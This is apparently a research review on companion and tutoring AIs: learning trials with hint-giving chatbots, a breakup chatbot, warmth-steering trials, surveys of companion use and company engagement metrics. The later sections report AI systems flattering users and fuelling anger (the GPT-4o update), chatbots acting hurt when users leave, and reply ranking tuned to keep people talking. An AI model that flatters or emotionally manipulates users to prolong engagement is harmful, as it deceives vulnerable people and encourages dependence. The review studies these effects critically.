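### Hints instead of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested deferral with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and the students practised and then took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Some classes practised with their books and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints.

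*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, includes the instructions for the hint-giving chatbot. The chatbot had to ask students to show their work before helping them. It then gave as little information as possible, adding more if they were still stuck, but never the full solution. It also told them whether their own answers were correct.

| How students practised | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
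|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 65% | 32% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, compared with using no AI. The hints prevented nearly all of the drop in exam scores. Students who had hints scored more than twice as high in practice as those who had only books and notes, but did no better in the exam.

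The harm probably came from students copying answers. When the researchers asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Its reasoning errors lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on their scores on the matching exam problems, which suggests that students hadn't absorbed the faulty reasoning. Students with the hint-giving chatbot sent more messages and increasingly tried their own answers. However, that chatbot also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so its advantage on the practice problems came partly from better information.

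The students misjudged what they had learned. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had done worse in the exam or learned less, and those who had received hints overestimated how well they had done. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* adds that even high-achieving students were too optimistic. If students can be wrong about an exam they have just taken, companion users could easily be wrong about whether they are getting better at handling arguments.

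### Making people think before they see advice

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a "diagnostic time-out" to avoid settling on the first explanation that comes to mind. Researchers call these techniques cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried three such techniques with an AI that gave advice about food.

The researchers analysed the choices of 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In the forcing designs, people had to click a button to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

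When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs still found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion at once. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing people to think recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, the forcing designs didn't improve results. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another.

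People found the forcing designs more complex. On average, they also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences were not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, though, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least and found most difficult. The extra effort may not fully explain the low ratings, because someone who trusts an AI is also more likely to follow its mistakes.

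The forcing designs mostly helped people who said they enjoyed thinking hard, but those people also liked the designs less. Designers may therefore get complaints from the users they are helping. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which covers AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

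In this experiment, people waited with a photograph and a menu of choices in front of them, so they had something to work on. Most of the people Tan and colleagues kept waiting for a chatbot's reply apparently did nothing with the time. A companion's pause might be more useful if it first asked the user to choose between two things to say to a friend. Even so, the photograph experiment measured decisions made with AI advice and did not test whether people later chose better without it.

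### Performance after the AI has gone

The best recent evidence on persistence comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). In three experiments with 1,222 people, a randomly chosen group could use GPT-5 while solving a series of problems, until the researchers removed it without warning. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so inaccurate answers like those in the Turkish trial can't explain the results. People could skip any problem, and because wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

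In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final fraction problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. But the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants in the AI group could reach three by asking the AI. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a test they took beforehand without AI, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In the third experiment, which tested reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

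The effect on persistence is less certain. People who had used AI skipped more problems in all three experiments, but in the second the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The skipping is also weak evidence of lasting habits, because it came minutes after the researchers took the AI away.

How people used the AI seems to matter a great deal. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had AI. These two groups of AI users had done about equally well beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more willing to make an effort.

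Other studies support the finding about ready answers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned something new with or without AI. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and did not save a significant amount of time. Those who delegated the work to AI scored lowest.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students started using AI, they scored 18% higher on homework and finished it 30% faster, but within six months their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who got high marks for homework done exceptionally quickly. Those who spent about as long on homework as students without AI lost little. The study was not randomised, so something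 else, such as declining interest in school, could have led some students both to outsource their homework and to do worse in exams. It is still valuable because it covers years of use, whereas most of the experiments lasted less than an hour.

A fully responsive AI does not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Half the groups could use ordinary ChatGPT. Students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, though the later gain was only marginally significant. They also enjoyed the work more. They guessed that AI had raised their scores by 3.0 points, which was close to the truth and far more accurate than the guesses in Turkey.

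Most students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. The 9% who only had it do the work for them submitted much better essays than students without AI, but they had lost this advantage a week later, when they wrote without help. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies and found that AI raised learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, a modest gain. The harm in some trials therefore seems to come from having the AI do the work, and an immediate, complete explanation can help people learn.

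Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that steered people towards different ways of using the same AI, including the one in Turkey. In four of them, steering people away from ready answers improved later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, a tutor designed to guide students did no better than ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice stopped some students from pasting in their questions but didn't raise their exam scores. This is reasonably good evidence for deferral, since people were randomly assigned to each version and most of the experiments found a benefit.

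Limited evidence also suggests that such designs can help students regulate their own learning, a skill closer to what a companion might develop. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, concludes that AI can support self-regulation if it is not allowed to give answers and focuses on strategy and reflection instead. The mentoring also had clear rules on safety and on when to involve a human, so banning answers alone might not have the same effect.

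### Ten minutes without the tutor

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested the effect of delaying help. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. One group had no AI, one could use an AI tutor throughout, and one had to read alone for ten minutes before the tutor became available. All the students then took the same test without AI.

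Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations above those with no AI. Those who had to wait for it scored only 0.13 above, which was not a statistically significant improvement, although the researchers had predicted that this group would do best. The difference between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), so the trial doesn't firmly establish that waiting did harm. But it doesn't support the idea that working alone first makes people learn more from the help that follows.

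This may be because of how the students used the tutor. In the message logs, students with constant access asked little at first and used the tutor more as they read. Those who had to wait sent a burst of long messages as soon as the tutor became available, then used it less. Fischer and colleagues think this burst disrupted their learning. A companion that closes overnight might cause a similar burst when it reopens, especially if users save up things to tell it.

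The delay was also the same for every student, regardless of need. Someone stuck on the second page waited as long as someone reading happily, and neither got a hint. The chatbot in Turkey was available throughout and adjusted its help to what the student had already tried. This may be why withholding the answer worked better there than delaying access to the tutor did in Berlin, though the two trials also differed in subject and in the students' ages.

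### A chatbot for breakups

Emotional problems are harder to study this way because there is no exam to take afterwards. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) came fairly close. The researchers randomly assigned 254 adults in the US and UK either to have one conversation with a chatbot called *overit* or only to fill in questionnaires in an app, and measured their distress a week later.

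The conversation lasted about 20 minutes. The chatbot first asked what had happened and looked for painful beliefs, such as "I'm not good enough". It had to identify at least one such belief before it could suggest alternatives. It then asked about the evidence for and against the belief, used "what if" questions to suggest other ways of seeing the breakup, and helped the person put into words what had changed. After at most 18 turns, it said a warm and definite goodbye.

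A separate call to the language model checked whether the conversation had reached each of these goals. Menzel and colleagues added this check because models trained to please people tend to agree with them, even when instructed to challenge a harmful belief.

Among those who completed the follow-up a week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the questionnaire group, from a starting level of about 35 in both. After about a month, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points. The chatbot may therefore have sped up a recovery that was happening anyway.

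The result shows that a well-targeted response can help someone more than a form can. But only the chatbot group saw a "breakup recovery score" based on their answers, and about a third of participants dropped out before the first follow-up. The average breakup had happened almost 18 months earlier, so the trial is weaker evidence about the first week after a breakup, when someone might message a companion every hour.

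*overit* responded to everything people told it but left much of the work to them. It handed questions back, as a deferring companion would, but chose questions that tested a particular belief. It also ended the conversation for good instead of inviting people to return. Some participants found its directness uncomfortable, while others valued it. Participants most often asked for shorter replies, fewer questions at a time and better pacing. So a chatbot can respond less in several ways and still take an active part in the conversation.

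### Writing without a reply

A private journal would be a better comparison than a questionnaire for testing whether a companion's replies help, because someone writing in a journal supplies every word and gets no replies. Menzel and colleagues acknowledge that telling the story of a breakup and thinking about what it meant may itself reduce distress. Their trial can't separate this effect from that of the chatbot's replies, because the comparison group did not spend 20 minutes writing about a breakup on paper.

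A fairer trial would give one group the chatbot and another the same sequence of written prompts, with no replies. The second group would name a painful belief, list the evidence for and against it, and then write another version of what had happened. If they felt as much better after a week as the chatbot group did, the prompts would be the useful part, and a companion could safely say much less. A third group, given only a blank page, would show whether the prompts were needed, since some people may just write out a painful thought again and again without them.

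### When deferral is likely to help

Deferring help is most likely to work when someone can nearly do the task already. The students in Turkey had just had a lesson on the topic, and Liu and colleagues excluded people who could not solve simple fractions. These studies therefore show the harm of giving ready answers to people who could have done much of the work themselves. In Berlin, the students who knew least gained most from having the tutor. A companion could reasonably ask someone who has made up with friends before to draft their own apology, but someone who has no idea how to begin may need to see an example first.

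The hint also has to be good. The chatbot in Turkey had the right answer and a list of likely mistakes for every problem, but a companion hears only one side of a quarrel and has no solution to check against. It may do better to ask users to explain their reasoning, such as why they think a friend is angry, because it can do that without knowing the answer. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites a combined analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain things to themselves led to moderate gains. The companion would still need to notice if explaining is making the user feel worse.

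Help should also increase if the first attempt fails. The hint-giving chatbot offered more help when students were still stuck, and it told them when they had got something right. None of these trials tested the effect of increasing help separately, but a companion that answers every question with another question would leave some users stuck. Someone who has tried twice to write a message and still can't should probably get a draft.

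Motivation may be the biggest difference between a student and a companion user. Students have exams to pass, and those in Berlin also earned money for correct answers. A person who opens a companion app after a bad day may not have agreed to practise anything, and can easily get a complete answer from another chatbot. Liu and colleagues therefore expect Socratic questions and limits on use to help only "at the margins". Deferral should work better for users who have chosen it, as Qiao's patient M did when he told ChatGPT never to rush to solutions.

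Some requests give the user little worth practising. Someone who asks for the number of a crisis line, for example, needs the number. A companion can also hold back its questions while a user is in danger or too upset to think, and ask them at a calmer time, such as when the user wants to know what to say to their sister.

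## Trials and long-term surveys of companion AI use

To find out how a companion AI's manner affects its users over time, researchers have to randomly assign people to different versions and follow them. Kirk and colleagues ran the largest such trial.

### Turning friendliness up and down

A language model represents the text of a message as long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. Kirk and colleagues looked for one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, that would push the model towards acting like a friend. They started with thousands of pairs of replies, each pair containing a friendly and a distant reply to the same message. They then adjusted the vector until adding it at one layer made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely.

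If h stands for the model's original numbers at that layer and v for the steering vector, the altered model works with

h + λv

where λ sets the strength. The five versions in the trial used values of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1, from coldest to warmest, and at 0 the model behaved as usual.

The trial steered the model instead of using a simpler prompt to be warm or cold, because users can talk a model out of prompted instructions. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" shifted prompted models by about four points on a ten-point scale, but shifted the steered model by less than a quarter of a point. Each participant's model therefore probably stayed about equally warm or cold all month. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated different versions, and their ratings of friendliness rose steadily with λ while the replies remained coherent.

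The vector also affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. On a sycophancy test, the model scored 37% at λ = −1.5 and 89% at +1.5, settings slightly beyond those in the trial. The warmer companions were therefore probably more flattering too, and the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 were still taking part on the last day. The researchers also randomized whether each person discussed personal matters, such as health and relationships, or debated UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results. Kirk and colleagues first posted the study in December 2025, and a revised preprint reaches the same main conclusions.

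### Liking it less and missing it more

The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones. Each figure is a difference in points on a scale of 0 to 100. All except the one for helpfulness are statistically significant.

| What participants reported | Warm settings minus cold settings |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI was likeable | +5.4 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 |
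| They felt connected to it and understood | +10.3 |
| They were sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| They saw it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| They expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. The warm versions' lead shrank from 11 points to 4, and slightly more than half of that change came from people getting used to a colder AI. If a company made its companion less friendly, first-day ratings might drop sharply, then partly recover within a month.

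The trial can't show how many users would have stayed for that month without payment, because the researchers paid participants for their time and gave them bonuses for completing each week. Outside a trial, someone who finds a companion cold can switch to a different one.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of λ = +0.5 and were lower at the warmer setting of +1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a machine puts people off when it overdoes emotional displays and claims of lived experience.

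Reducing friendliness can therefore have opposite effects depending on where a product starts. A companion that gushes might become more appealing, and harder to give up, if its maker toned it down slightly. To weaken attachment, the maker would have to reduce friendliness well below the level at which attachment peaks. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was about as friendly as λ = 0.28, and newer models tended to be friendlier than older ones. If that trend has continued, general chatbots have been moving towards the setting that produced the strongest attachment.

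Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been ordinary sadness about losing it. But over the same month, people felt less and less connected to the AI and less understood by it, especially with the warm versions. In a growing friendship, one would expect people to feel more understood as parting came to bother them more.

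Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the AI and their separation distress went up or down. Both rose for 45% of them and fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the AI more without becoming sadder to leave it. The remaining 23% came to like it less but grew sadder when conversations ended, which the researchers consider a possible sign of developing dependence.

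The researchers expressed the added risk as a "number needed to harm", an epidemiological measure of how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected. It equals one divided by the difference in risk. The number was 23 for warm versions compared with cold ones, a difference of about 4 percentage points. It was 11, a difference of about 9 percentage points, for people who talked about personal matters with a warm version compared with people who debated policy with a cold one.

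The word "harm" is rather strong for this result, because the main analysis counted only the direction of each trend. It grouped someone whose liking fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly with someone who was becoming seriously dependent. The pattern is a reason to follow people for longer, but it doesn't show that one in 23 users was harmed.

The questionnaires on emotional and social health showed almost no difference between warm and cold versions. The estimated difference in emotional health, which covered depression, anxiety and general well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and social contact, was 0.04 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Warm versions lifted people's mood slightly more during each conversation, but this effect faded over the month.

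The subject of conversation mattered a little more. People who talked about personal matters finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who debated policy. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 people in a second trial who had talked to the AI only once. After a month, the policy debaters had better emotional health than these people, while those who talked about personal matters were no different. Talking about personal matters may therefore have done no direct harm, but taken time that people could have spent on something more beneficial. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

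At the end of the month, participants learned that the AI's servers would shut down, and they could either finish at once or spend extra time saying goodbye. Overall, 44% chose to say goodbye, including a surprisingly large share of those with the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to that version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings, perhaps because a formal reply to a farewell feels like a snub. The breakup chatbot *overit* avoided this by ending its only conversation with a warm and definite goodbye, so a companion can presumably be reserved for most of a conversation and still end it kindly.

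### Comparisons with other chatbots, word games and a stranger

Two other trials of different products had less consistent results on dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. It randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice that was more responsive and emotionally expressive, and also assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

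On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so both changes could have had another cause, such as a holiday or a change of season. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed. There was no sign that the engaging voice caused more dependence than the neutral one, although Kirk and colleagues had found stronger attachment to warmer models.

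Part of this disagreement may arise because Fang and colleagues compared people with equal use. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text, and those who talked for longer were more dependent. By holding use equal, the researchers may have removed some of the harm that an engaging voice does by keeping people talking. The voices also differed from text in ways other than warmth. People who talked to the neutral voice for a long time each day socialised less and had more compulsive use than comparable people who typed.

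The two trials also had different results for personal conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more than people who debated policy. In the one by Fang and colleagues, personal topics led to slightly less dependence than a free choice of topic. The different comparison groups may explain this, since a policy debate gives people little reason to want the AI's advice between sessions, whereas people with a free choice could talk about whatever interested them. In both trials, personal conversations were associated with slightly worse well-being, with greater loneliness in one and poorer emotional health in the other.

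Heavier users in the trial by Fang and colleagues ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and a person having a lonely month may talk for longer, so heavy use may not have caused these differences. If it did, that would be a good reason to limit sessions. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user about 28, so the trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion all evening.

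Comparing chatbot use with another activity can show whether the chatbot has any effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships.

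The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to after one and two weeks, but not at the end. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people. The result could equally mean that the conversations left people feeling they lacked company, because the questions covered only what they wanted or needed at that moment.

People who wanted more company at the start were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their relationships, mostly for the better. Seeing it as humanlike was not linked to their scores on a questionnaire about social health. They may have noticed a benefit the questionnaire missed, or they may have judged Replika's effects favorably because they had come to like it.

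In a follow-up survey four weeks after the study, 22% of respondents from the Replika group had used Replika again, while 62% of those from the word-game group had played word games again. This is somewhat reassuring about addiction, at least for people who try a companion because researchers ask them to. It also suggests caution in interpreting the stronger wish for future AI companionship that Kirk and colleagues found, since people may report such a wish without acting on it. But the trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it could have missed modest effects. It also couldn't show whether a companion takes time away from friends, because both groups spent the same time on a screen.

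UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 students in their first term of university texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal.

In this trial, the chatbot's many supportive replies did no more to reduce loneliness than a journal, which never replies. This is the closest any of these trials comes to comparing a companion with an object that can't respond, such as a blanket. But neither the chatbot nor the journal reduced loneliness, so the result doesn't support making companions silent. New students may also be unusually good partners for one another, because many are looking for friends and live near enough to meet.

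### A year with Character.AI

Trials lasting a few weeks can miss changes that build up slowly. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The researchers asked how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

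People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and confide in them more a year later, even after the researchers controlled for how much they had done so at first. People who don't originally come to a chatbot for company can therefore apparently start using it for that. But 108 of the 439 people had stopped using chatbots altogether, so use did not always deepen.

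None of the three kinds of chatbot use at the start directly predicted well-being a year later, but Zhang and colleagues found small indirect associations of −0.02 to −0.03. People who used chatbots more at the start tended to use them more at the end, and higher use at the end was associated with lower well-being. An association of −0.03 means that someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower by this route, a difference too small to notice in a friend.

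The researchers then tested whether time with other people could explain the link. Those who used chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time this way had lower well-being. For intensity of use, multiplying these two associations (−0.17 and roughly 0.14) gives an indirect association of about −0.02. Once the researchers adjusted for time with others, the remaining link between chatbot use and well-being was no longer statistically significant.

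This fits the idea that companions displace human contact, but also other explanations. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, when they also measured current chatbot use and well-being. Someone who had moved to a new city might see fewer friends, feel worse and turn to Character.AI, all because of the move. The survey results would look the same as if using the chatbot had led that person to see fewer friends.

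The well-being measure also makes a link with human contact more likely, because it included questions about loneliness, belonging and support from others. People who saw their friends often would tend to score higher regardless of their other circumstances.

63% of the original participants did not complete the second survey, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Participants who had used chatbots most intensively and those with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but adjusting can't establish what happened to the people who didn't return.

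*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and found signs that loneliness and social chatbot use influence each other. People who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more for company. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt lonelier on a single question about emotional isolation, but greater use did not predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. The analyses were exploratory and the broader measure was more stable, so the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is somewhat better than the evidence that chatbots make them lonely.

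The people most likely to want a companion AI may benefit least from it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), users with few social contacts who went to companions for emotional support had lower well-being. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study in which Replika users' Reddit posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups.

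The researchers at Aalto also interviewed 18 companion users, who often said they had started during a period of loneliness, grief or a breakup. People going through these things would probably write sadder posts with or without Replika. The account describes the study as one of the first causal examinations of long-term effects, but that claim holds only if the comparison groups included people who had recently had similar troubles.

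### What teenagers gain and lose from constant availability

Surveys of adults rarely describe what it is like to use a companion AI late at night. The Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected give more detail. The researchers reworded the posts to protect people's privacy, and the accounts below paraphrase those reworded versions.

Some posters most valued being able to ask for support when they needed it, without waiting for permission, an appointment or another person to become free. This may especially appeal to teenagers who want help but also want independence from their parents. Others valued a listener who wouldn't judge them. One poster tried out different pronouns in a chat because this felt less awkward than trying them with a person. Another found it easier to describe panic through a fictional scene than to explain it to someone directly.

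Practising with an AI sometimes led people to act outside the chat. After practising romantic conversations with an AI, one poster found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. That counts as development, but the AI helped by answering, so one that responded less probably would not have served this person better.

Other accounts describe harms from the same availability. One poster used a companion almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another kept using the chatbot instead of revising when exams were close. A third had spent lessons thinking about the chatbot and so took no pleasure in doing well in several hard classes, a problem that school grades would not have revealed.

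Some posters came to find people disappointing by comparison. One said the chatbot provided most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because this seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real. Some chatbots encouraged such feelings by acting upset when users said they were going away. Designing companions never to claim to be hurt might remove that guilt, whereas quiet hours wouldn't.

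The posts offer mixed evidence about restricting access. One person had a panic attack when they woke up and found the site unavailable. Another had used an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor. Not every poster who wrote about age limits opposed them, and one wanted sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. Such users might accept nightly closing hours if they knew about them in advance and had somewhere else to turn.

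Namvarpour and colleagues selected posts in a way that favoured reports of problems. Their filter gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, and they instructed the model that picked out quotations to prioritise dependence and difficulty stopping. A teenager who chats for half an hour and then goes to bed has little reason to post about it, and such a post would have been less likely to pass the filter.

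### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) comes closest to testing limited availability. Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked access to more than thirty such products.

Those who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

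Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Nearly 8% mentioned turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Others said they had more free time or paid closer attention in conversations. About 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives, and 9% described negative or mixed effects. The benefit was greater for people with older ChatGPT accounts, but not for those who used ChatGPT more each day.

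This is stronger evidence of displacement than the Character.AI survey, because the researchers controlled who lost access. It also suggests a useful form of deferral, in which the companion sometimes asks "who do you know who has done this before?" That might lead to some of the same contact with other people while users keep access to the companion. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, but their participants seem to have benefited partly from asking other people ordinary questions.

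The trial is less informative about people who depend on a companion for comfort. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and only about 3% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Everyone had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People who rely on a companion to get through the night would probably have refused, and any who agreed might have found the two weeks much harder. Participants also knew whether their break was long or short, which could have influenced how they described their social lives.

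A complete two-week break from AI also differs from using a companion that stops responding at eleven each night. During the break, a person with a question has to ask someone else or go without an answer, but with quiet hours they can wait until morning.

None of these studies compared a companion that was always available with the same companion on limited hours, and none compared one that always replied to one that sometimes didn't. Hwang and colleagues offered their plain chatbot only once a week, but had no comparison group with daily access to it. To test quiet hours, researchers would have to randomly assign companion users to the same AI with or without a nightly closing time, then record whether they slept, messaged a friend or opened another chatbot.

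## What companies measure and what responding less would cost them

Companies that make companion AIs could easily test quiet hours. They already run A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of users, often thousands at a time, get different versions of a product. But the tests they have described mostly measure ratings and use, and a companion that responds less may well do badly on both at first.

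### From a click to a personality

A company usually collects signs of what users like, such as thumbs-up clicks or the number of messages they send, and uses them to train a model or choose between versions. It releases the version that scores higher, then collects new data from its users. If clingy replies get more messages in return, each round will favour them, even if nobody decided that the companion should be clingy.

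Chai Research runs an app that offers AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, a 2023 paper from the company, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues considered engagement the most important quality of a social chatbot. They assumed that people who found a chatbot captivating would talk to it for longer and come back more often.

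Paying people to judge replies was expensive, so the researchers relied on what users did. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user wrote again and bad if the user didn't. They trained a small language model on millions of these cases to estimate, for any possible reply r,

R(r) = the probability that the user writes again after r, given the conversation so far

The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app showed only the one with the highest R. The researchers compared users of this system with users of the same chatbot without the scoring. They also planned to keep retraining both models on new conversations.

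This rule counts the last reply before every goodbye as a failure. Suppose someone writes that they feel calmer and might go to bed. "Sleep well" will probably end the conversation, while "What upset you most?" will probably get an answer and so a higher score. The rule gives the last reply the same score whether the user left out of boredom or because the conversation had helped.

Chai also found that delaying replies by one second shortened the average conversation by 3%, and delaying them by two seconds shortened it by 6%. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, longer waits had no significant effect on how many messages people sent, but those people had a task to finish, whereas Chai's users could leave whenever they liked. Chai's paper gives no margin of error for the delays, and the loss might not keep growing at the same rate up to twenty seconds. Still, a company that judged versions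 by conversation length would have reason to reject even a two-second delay.

### The GPT-4o update

Many people used GPT-4o as a companion, though OpenAI did not build it as one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April 2025 update to the model went wrong. In training this kind of update, OpenAI scores several of the model's replies on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

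For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the new score and other changes had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. It did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the clicks, so their role is likely but not proven.

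OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its A/B tests suggested that users liked the new model, while some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. The company relied on the user results, released the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested several candidate versions, and users preferred the one called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered people and was too eager to keep conversations going. After the failure, OpenAI went back to the previous version, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, considered that one too sycophantic as well. The company didn't want to return to an even older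 version and lose gains in maths, science and coding.

*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), describes the method behind GPT-4o's popularity. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this training were not appreciably better at science or reasoning, so users were evidently choosing replies for other qualities. Some staff warned that overusing the method could make the model unsafe.

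Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases show why a high approval rate among ordinary users is not enough, since an A/B test averages over everyone and can miss serious harm to a few people. They can't show how often the chatbot caused the crisis.

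### What companions do when users say goodbye

When users say they are leaving, a company can see fairly clearly what they want. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that users said farewell in between 12% and 23% of conversations across three sets of chatbot conversations, and more often in long ones.

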